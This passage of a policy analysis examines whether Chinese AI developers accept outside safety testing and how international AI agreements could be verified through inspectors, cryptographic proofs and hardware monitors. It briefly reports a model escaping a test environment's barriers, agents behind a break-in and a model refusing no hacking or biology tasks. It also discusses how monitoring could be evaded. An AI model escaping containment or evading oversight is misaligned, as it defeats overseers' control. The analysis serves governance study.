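Official guidance on the most severe dangers is less binding. On September 14, 2026, the national committee for cyber security standards issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, drafted with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this committee China's most influential AI standards body. The framework covers models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and it asks developers to check safety during training. Zhao stressed that it is only guidance. The framework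 gives independent evaluators no legal right to follow a model's training, as Anthropic has offered to let METR do.

CAICT runs the most regular tests. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the results it reports don't name the model, so customers usually can't tell which models are risky. Companies could register for the 2026 round, after which CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise results.

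Another state institute, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, began recruiting companies in July 2026 to help build a national safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 specific risks. Some may involve hacking or weapons, but neither is one of the six dimensions.

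### Refusing foreigners is not refusing everyone

A list of everyone who examines Chinese developers' models does not support the conclusion that these developers reject outside testing, though looking only at whether they admit METR would.

| Who tests Chinese models | What they examine | Do they need the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC | Public services, including training data and algorithms | Yes, and the law requires it |
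| CAICT | Models that companies register, in the 2026 round | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Severe risks such as hacking, weapons and loss of control | No, if they can download the model or buy access |
| Foreign institutes, nonprofits and rival companies | Mostly hacking and biological abilities | No, if they can download the model or buy access |

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has tested models for dangers that include helping with biological and chemical weapons, deceiving people and copying themselves. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, publishes a monitor, in Chinese and English, of 47 Chinese and foreign models. It launched the second version in July 2026, and by August the monitor's risk scores had risen severalfold, according to AI Safety in China (2026). Concordia has published unfavourable findings about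 Chinese models from within China, which a general taboo on outside scrutiny would have made difficult.

There is little evidence about how Chinese developers respond to foreign evaluators. No well-known case exists in which a foreign evaluator asked for an unreleased Chinese model and the developer refused, so the outcome is unknown and can't be counted as a refusal.

A foreign testing institute would also have trouble finding a Chinese counterpart to exchange access with. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and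 it launched the Shanghai commitments in July 2025. Unlike the British and American institutes, it was not set up to test models itself, although several of its members do.

Through the network, China discussed frontier risks outside the UN, the forum it usually prefers. Singer and his co-authors thought the government backed the network mainly to take part in global discussions. If they are right, the network's existence is better evidence of whether China will attend a meeting than of whether a Chinese company will hand over a model for testing.

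### Access without consent

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so foreigners have tested them extensively. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic, a direct competitor, tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, and its researchers wrote that the model had crossed a threshold that GLM-5.2 had not (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Standard reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at AISI in August 2026.

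Outside testers don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. Ranking countries by how many foreign bodies have tested their models might therefore put China ahead of the United States, where the leading developers keep their weights secret. Ranking them by how often developers have agreed to a foreign test might put China last. Neither ranking would be strong evidence of how willing developers are to accept outside testing.

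Open release is weaker evidence that companies accept outside testing if they do it for reasons other than scrutiny. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, argued that Chinese companies do it to survive. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and an open model lets customers run it on their own machines while the company gains a following among programmers worldwide. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has also begun releasing the parameters of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chinese developers do argue that openness lets security teams inspect and adapt models for defence, and that argument has some practical support. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

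Whatever a developer's motive for publishing a model's parameters, outsiders can use them to remove the model's safeguards or study its internal workings, which few evaluators of closed models can do without the developer's help. But outsiders can't see the training data, earlier versions or what employees noticed during development. They may also be testing something different from what Chinese customers use, because a public service in China can have a separate monitor that cuts off conversations, and the downloaded model doesn't include it.

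A staged release is a better test of willingness, because foreign evaluators need the developer's permission to test the model between the first limited access and the publication of its parameters. If Z.ai staged its next release and gave a foreign institute early access, that would be evidence that it accepts outside testing, which tests on downloaded models can't provide.

### Suspicion of a rival's rules

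The best argument for strategic culture as an explanation comes from what Chinese officials and scholars say about who writes the tests. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua, argued in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that assessments of frontier models rely mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Dong also argued that access to the most advanced models follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" had become tools of industrial policy.

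Similar beliefs appear in official documents. Framework 3.0 lists supply cuts caused by some countries' export controls as a safety risk of AI. It also includes respect for national sovereignty, and a right not to be forced to take sides, among the principles of trustworthy AI, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. An analyst could code this written non-aligning norm now and use it to forecast how China will answer future requests from foreign inspectors.

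If the norm holds, Chinese developers will accept a test from one body and refuse the same test from another. They do accept domestic testing, which fits, but the comparison is poor because domestic testers have legal powers or keep names out of their results. Zhipu's signature at Seoul fits less well because Britain and South Korea, both American allies, led that initiative. Chinese researchers also don't seem to mind where a method comes from. When Tsinghua launched an AI safety centre in July 2026, speakers presented work that drew on METR, Apollo Research and AISI, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

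Chinese officials also have ordinary reasons to be suspicious of American proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and embedded evaluators, but also for measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expected Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of such a proposal. Officials from almost any background would do the same if a competitor's chief executive proposed safety rules together with a block on chip sales to their country.

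And suspicion of Americans can't explain why CAICT, a Chinese institute testing Chinese models, leaves most of the names out.

### Price wars and few rewards

The Chinese AI market is exceptionally competitive. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro by 75%. Lin counted about 5,100 Chinese AI firms and described rivals hiring away each other's researchers. A company with almost no profit margin has good reason to avoid weeks of testing that its competitors skip.

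Customers have given Chinese AI developers little reason to accept more outside testing. Lin cited a study in which Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1% of worldwide model downloads, slightly more than the American share of 15.9%, even though their developers had published hardly any safety results. Chinese companies also face less pressure from the public and their own staff. The Straits Times reported that, unlike American companies, they had not had whistleblowers and senior executives calling for a slowdown.

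Financial pressure can also encourage caution. Zhao pointed out that a company will release products faster if it must show growth to raise money, but may postpone training if it runs out of money for computing. Zhipu and MiniMax are now publicly listed, and their shareholders could one day ask for audits.

If commerce matters more than nationality, American companies in a similar position should behave like Chinese ones. Labenz, whose podcast Anthropic sponsors, argued that most of the reported safety gap would disappear if one left out OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's scores, the American average is 1.04 points above the Chinese one, and leaving out those two companies reduces the gap by less than half, to 0.59. Even this test favors Labenz's claim, because removing the two best performers necessarily lowers the American average. But xAI scores below Z.ai, and Mistral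 scores below all three Chinese developers, which partly supports him.

### Manus and the power of the state

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from dealing with foreigners even after they have signed an agreement. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, an AI agent maker with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the two companies to undo the deal. According to Lin, China had never before used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition.

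The Manus case concerned ownership, which outside testing doesn't transfer. But executives who watched regulators undo a $2 billion purchase would be unwise to give foreign evaluators access to an unreleased model without asking regulators first. The threat of intervention may deter them even if no official has ever objected to foreign testing. Researchers would then see only that the companies never offered access.

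A cultural explanation is more plausible in China than in the United States because state control lets officials' suspicions influence companies more directly. In the earlier invented example, wary officials caused a refusal in just 28% of cases, partly because only half of their suspicions led to a law or an instruction. If regulators who speak to companies every week acted on every suspicion, the figure would double to 56%.

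However, the state's power over companies doesn't determine how it will use that power. The regulator that could forbid a foreign test also made companies wait for domestic approval in 2023. Beijing reversed its position on foreign access to audit papers after Congress passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. A forecaster needs to know what officials want at the time and whether they can get it. Lin noted that officials softened their 2023 rules under pressure from industry and have struggled to stop the price wars.

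### Rules about content

Much of the pattern in SemiAnalysis's count follows from what Chinese law requires. The binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. Developers have to satisfy the regulator about what a chatbot says to the public, but they don't have to measure whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station, or publish the result. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose views ChinAI summarised, said that regulation of frontier AI does not require regular simulated attacks on models and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

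An outside count misses test results that companies report only to the government. If a company tested a model thoroughly, sent the results to the CAC and published nothing, SemiAnalysis would still place it among the 813. Some open-weight models may also escape the review because, as Zhao explained, simply publishing a model's parameters may not count under the rules as providing a service to the public.

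Strategic culture could have influenced these priorities. Framework 3.0 lists "cognitive warfare" and threats to ideological security among the dangers of AI. These concerns resemble the fear of ideological contamination that Johnston found in one of China's strategic cultures. Someone who knew this might have correctly predicted that Chinese testers would examine political content closely. CAICT and the company Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 model and reported that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content risk.

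That supports a cultural explanation of what inspectors look for, but not of whether developers let them in. The support may also be temporary. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, and agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and recalls under guidance issued in May 2026. If the new rules require tests of dangerous capabilities and Chinese developers then comply, their earlier silence will look like a response to the law at the time rather than a product of culture.

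### Proof and promises

Chinese experts give several reasons for the difference. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they had incidents like the American ones. Others have argued that slowing down would only preserve the American lead. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that no single country or company could solve the problem alone (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

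Dong's argument is the most useful of these for a forecaster because it assumes mutual suspicion and still recommends inspection. A Chinese safety pledge that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure Washington, and Beijing cannot separate American evaluations from American companies' interests. Dong thought it a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, and pointed out that Cold War rivals had agreed to arms control without it. Dong recommended that rival countries jointly design AI tests that third parties can repeat, with independent checks that do not expose a model's parameters or trade secrets.

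Dong's article is one scholar's view and doesn't bind any Chinese company, and it doesn't propose that American officials inspect Chinese laboratories. But an analyst who coded only the first half of the article would have classified Dong as hostile to foreign testing.

A hypothetical example illustrates the problem Dong described. Suppose a Chinese developer says it removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse, and that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 70% to 50%. If true, this would be a real sacrifice in a market where companies compete on their models' abilities.

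If the developer published the parameters, anyone could repeat the hacking test and check the 50%, but checking the 70% would require a version of the model that still had the missing material. Outsiders also couldn't confirm from the parameters alone what the developer had removed. They would need its training records, which would show whether the company had kept its word but also reveal much about how it builds its models.

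## Does culture matter more when verification becomes more intrusive?

Cultural resistance probably grows as inspectors ask for more access, but that doesn't mean culture decides more cases. Almost any government, whatever its culture, would have reason to refuse inspectors who could copy a frontier model or locate a secret military data centre. Culture is most likely to decide the outcome when an inspection reaches deep into a country's AI industry but exposes little of value, and no inspection method can yet reliably do both.

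### Too little access and too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to arm less when doing so could save them both money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

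Coe and Vaynman argued that governments refuse intrusive inspections because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help her own side in a war or an arms race. They called this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, an agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but little enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both requirements.

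A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a government would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if inspectors caught it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

40p ≥ 60(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.6

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 30 to the inspecting government, which will abandon it if its inspectors learn secrets worth more than 30.

| Inspection design | Chance of catching a cheat | Expected gain from cheating | Value of secrets exposed | Result |
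|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | +30 | 5 | Fails, because cheating pays |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 95% | −35 | 70 | Fails, because it exposes too much |
| Equipment counts at listed sites | 70% | −10 | 20 | Passes |

If inspection exposed no secrets, the two sides could always reach an agreement, no matter how tempting cheating was, because they could increase inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman showed that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

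Culture could affect the estimates officials use in this calculation. If wary officials on the inspected side thought the equipment counts would be worth 35 to their rival instead of 20, they would reject the third design. If the inspecting side thought the other could gain 120 by cheating instead of 60, it would want at least a 75% chance of detection, which the third design would not provide. The second design would fail whatever the inspected side's culture, because it exposes far too much.

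Governments with very different traditions have refused inspection because of this trade-off. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of air and land forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned in 1932 that the shortage was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Ministers also feared that France would discover how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. Limits on battleships avoided the problem because battleships took years to build and spies could easily watch the work.

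Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

A British cabinet and an Iraqi dictator thus behaved in much the same way, which suggests that the danger of inspection matters more than culture. However, Coe and Vaynman did not measure culture, and their evidence mostly concerns how dangerous officials believed inspections were. Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them, so earlier Soviet leaders' fears may have been partly cultural.

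A country's general secrecy also complicates the comparison. Coe and Vaynman expect closed societies to find inspection more dangerous than open ones do, because inspectors can learn more that isn't already public. A closed government may therefore refuse inspection for practical reasons, even if its secrecy began as a cultural habit.

### What would an AI inspector see?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), one of two July 2025 reports on how governments could check an AI agreement, divides the work into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a government's declared computing follows the rules, and that the government has no large undeclared computing elsewhere. They can do much of the first part inside known buildings. To rule out a secret data centre, they may need to know about the country's electricity grid, its chip supplies and perhaps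 its military bases. The second part is therefore closer to the design that exposed too much.

Most verification proposals focus on computing hardware, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) called one of the most promising areas. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy data and code. Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, distinguished three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

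| Approach | What inspectors would see | What a dishonest inspector might take | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by people | Buildings, equipment, records and staff | Locations, staff contacts and anything she can remember | Usable now, but easy for a small, loyal group to evade |
| Cryptographic or computational proof | Mostly a yes or no answer about a specific claim | Little from the proof itself, more from any computer that holds the underlying data | Simple proofs work, but complete proofs for large models are impractical |
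| Monitoring built into infrastructure | Chip activity, network traffic or power use | Model parameters or training methods, if the device is insecure | Some chip features exist, but most systems still need development and testing |

**Oversight by people.** According to the second report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, an inspector walking through a data centre would learn little. She would see the layout, the machines and how they were connected, but couldn't read a model's parameters by looking at the computer that stored them. But she would learn the building's location, which matters if the armed forces rely on it. A spy on the inspection team could also recruit a data centre employee.

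An inspector who reads code or training records is a greater security risk because she will remember what she read. Harack and colleagues suggested that such an assessor could report only whether the developer had complied, then accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company. In extreme cases, she might have to live in isolation. Few good engineers would probably apply for the job under these conditions.

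Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to introduce. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Physical inspection is slow. With millions of AI chips in use, inspectors could check each data centre thoroughly once and then return for repairs, random checks or suspected violations, but they couldn't keep re-examining every chip.

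A cryptographic commitment is a digital fingerprint of information, such as a developer's training data. Inspectors can't reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but they can use it to tell if the developer later submits different data for a check.

A zero-knowledge proof could convince inspectors that a developer had followed a rule without showing them the underlying data. This would almost eliminate the trade-off, but Harack and colleagues found that it required too much computing to use at scale and doubted that it could answer every important question about AI. Dong was more optimistic and wrote that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. That is true of narrow claims, such as whether someone has altered a record of the tools a model used, but such proofs are not yet practical for a whole training run.

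Inspectors could also repeat selected parts of a training run and compare the results with the developer's records. They would need a secure computing cluster, which would hold data worth stealing. None of these methods would reveal a second model the developer had trained on undeclared machines.

Monitoring devices could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the developer declared. Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place, to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Some recent chips also have a security feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a mutually approved program on private data and see only the result.

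Someone could use the same devices for spying by hiding an extra function in them. Even a power meter can reveal data that an AI chip is processing if it takes a thousand readings a second, though averages over longer periods are much safer. Chips are harder to trust than meters because no one can examine an advanced chip's complete structure without destroying it. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt a security feature designed in California, and American officials would have good reason to doubt one from Huawei.

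### How ready are these methods?

Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They thought separate monitoring devices might take only months to develop and install, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years.

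Baker and colleagues were more cautious about the hardware. They suggested a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expected that governments could evade the monitoring until engineers made substantial progress. Their methods also mainly cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a government could run a dangerous model on a small scale without inspectors noticing.

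Harack and colleagues also noted that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, concluded that verifying AI agreements was politically infeasible but did not consider methods that protect privacy. Such methods weaken that conclusion, but they depend on the security of the computers that run them. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody believed that any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a government with strong hacking abilities.

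Sixteen months later, Shih and colleagues still described the methods as varying in maturity. Demand for verification had meanwhile grown. The American think tank IFP reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. IFP recommended preparing verification measures through the talks with China.

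### Two opposed hypotheses

One hypothesis is that culture matters more as verification becomes more intrusive, because letting foreign officials into data centres affects a country's sovereignty far more than publishing test scores does. If so, beliefs about outsiders should explain more of the difference in countries' compliance at level 5, where foreigners inspect training records or computing facilities, than at level 3, where outsiders test a model before release.

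The opposing hypothesis is that deeper access raises the material stakes so much that culture hardly matters. Officials from any culture would hesitate to risk losing their country's best model or revealing the location of a military computer. If so, governments with similar secrets and similar fears of cheating should behave alike.

| Government | If culture matters more | If material stakes take over |
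|---|---|---|
| China | Refuses resident American inspectors even if they could learn nothing useful, but accepts a body in which it has an equal say | Refuses any inspector who could expose its methods or chip supply, and accepts more as the risk of leaks falls |
| United States | Accepts evaluators from close allies but refuses an international body with the same access | Protects its lead from all foreign inspectors, and wants more inspection as China catches up |
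| A non-aligned state without a frontier developer | Objects more strongly to great-power inspectors as they go deeper, although it has little to hide | Accepts deep inspection in exchange for chips or access to advanced models |

In practice, culture and material interests can predict the same behavior. An inventory of Chinese chips would help American officials judge how well their export controls were working, so China would have a material reason to refuse it. Congress limited international chemical inspections in ways that fit an attachment to sovereignty, but the United States would also have a material reason to resist AI inspections, because its companies have the most valuable AI secrets to lose. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that competition over AI left the US-China talks vulnerable to worries about access and verification.

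Offering the same inspection under different authorities would reveal most in the non-aligned state, because it has the fewest secrets to protect. But such a state has no frontier model to inspect, so its choice would reveal less about the countries that matter most to an agreement.

Sovereignty also involves control, which better encryption can't always protect. Harack and colleagues describe one design in which the developer and the inspecting government would both hold keys to a newly trained model. The developer couldn't use its own model until the inspectors finished and released their key. The inspectors would learn no secrets, but they could delay an expensive product. A government might refuse this design because it found it humiliating to need foreign permission, or because it expected the other side to use the key as leverage.

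Both hypotheses could be partly right, because culture can create more resistance without changing more decisions. Suppose a government rates a foreign test of an unreleased model at +40 before considering culture, and cultural resistance subtracts 10, so it accepts. It rates an inspection that could let inspectors copy the model at -100, and cultural resistance subtracts 60, but it would refuse even without that resistance. If engineers then found an equally deep inspection that leaked almost nothing, the rating before culture might rise to +30. If cultural resistance still subtracted 60, the government would now refuse because of culture alone.

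Better technology could therefore make culture matter more in practice by removing the ordinary reasons for refusal. For now, the material risks are large enough to explain most refusals at level 5.

Domestic politics could matter more than culture or secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argued that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that have relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expect deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If she is right, an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing may have to wait for a political opening, even if the technology is ready.

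### Can better design reduce resistance?

Designers of an AI agreement could try to make inspection feel less like submission to a rival. Their ideas for doing this remain proposals, because no international agreement on frontier AI with verification exists. Most of these proposals would reduce material risks as well as cultural resistance.

Equal obligations are the simplest approach, and they might appeal to a government like India's, which has often objected to unequal rules. But they can still affect countries unequally. If China and the United States each opened ten data centres to inspectors, the country with the better training methods would have more to lose from each visit. The two countries could limit that risk by expanding access in small, simultaneous steps, so that neither had to expose much before the other did.

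Governments could also build the monitoring equipment together. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) pointed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests. Their work helped arms control talks progress. During the INF missile negotiations, American officials proposed installing a sensor at a Soviet factory to recognise banned missiles as they left, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. An AI monitor would need to be similarly narrow. For instance, it could confirm that a declared training run used the declared amount of computing without copying any data.

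Joint construction is more realistic for a network monitor than for an advanced AI chip because factories can make simple monitoring devices with older technology that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues also recommended publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. If China accepted a jointly built monitor after refusing an American one, the reason might be that its engineers could check for hidden functions, so its acceptance wouldn't show that the design had overcome cultural resistance.

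Neutral inspectors could in principle see everything and report only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman warned that both governments would have to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why that trust may be hard to earn, and inspectors from neutral countries can still be bribed or hacked.

Harack and colleagues proposed a neutral data centre that both AI superpowers would verify and guard. Each government could send encrypted data there for tests, and each might keep the right to wipe the computers if someone attacked the site. A middle power such as Singapore might want to host it, although Harack and colleagues expected the host to gain little power over the other two. The site would be an extremely attractive target because it would contain both superpowers' secrets. Harack and colleagues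 said construction could begin immediately, but acknowledged that there was no publicly known robust solution to the site's security problems.

Testing a model on the host's premises would keep it in its own country but expose the inspectors' test questions. At least some of these need to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Confidential computing is supposed to protect the model from the inspectors and the questions from the developer. But someone with physical control of the machine may be able to defeat it, so the inspectors would also have to monitor the hardware, which would bring foreigners or their equipment back into the building.

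A less intrusive arrangement would be modeled on civil aviation, with an international body checking each country's regulator instead of its AI developers. Harack and colleagues expected governments under inspection to prefer this arrangement and their rivals to trust it less. The international body might miss cheating that the regulator was helping to hide.

Negotiators may also feel pressure to leave out the activities that are hardest to verify. A commentary in War on the Rocks recommended that designers of AI limits study the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests. Governments could similarly agree to count the chips in large data centres but exclude military models. Such an agreement might meet little cultural resistance mainly because it avoided the inspections most likely to provoke resistance.

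Baker and colleagues recommended pilot programmes to develop and test verification methods. Two governments could try the verification equipment in an otherwise empty data centre, on an old model whose parameters were already public. Inspectors would have almost nothing to steal, so fear of losing AI secrets could hardly explain a refusal to take part.
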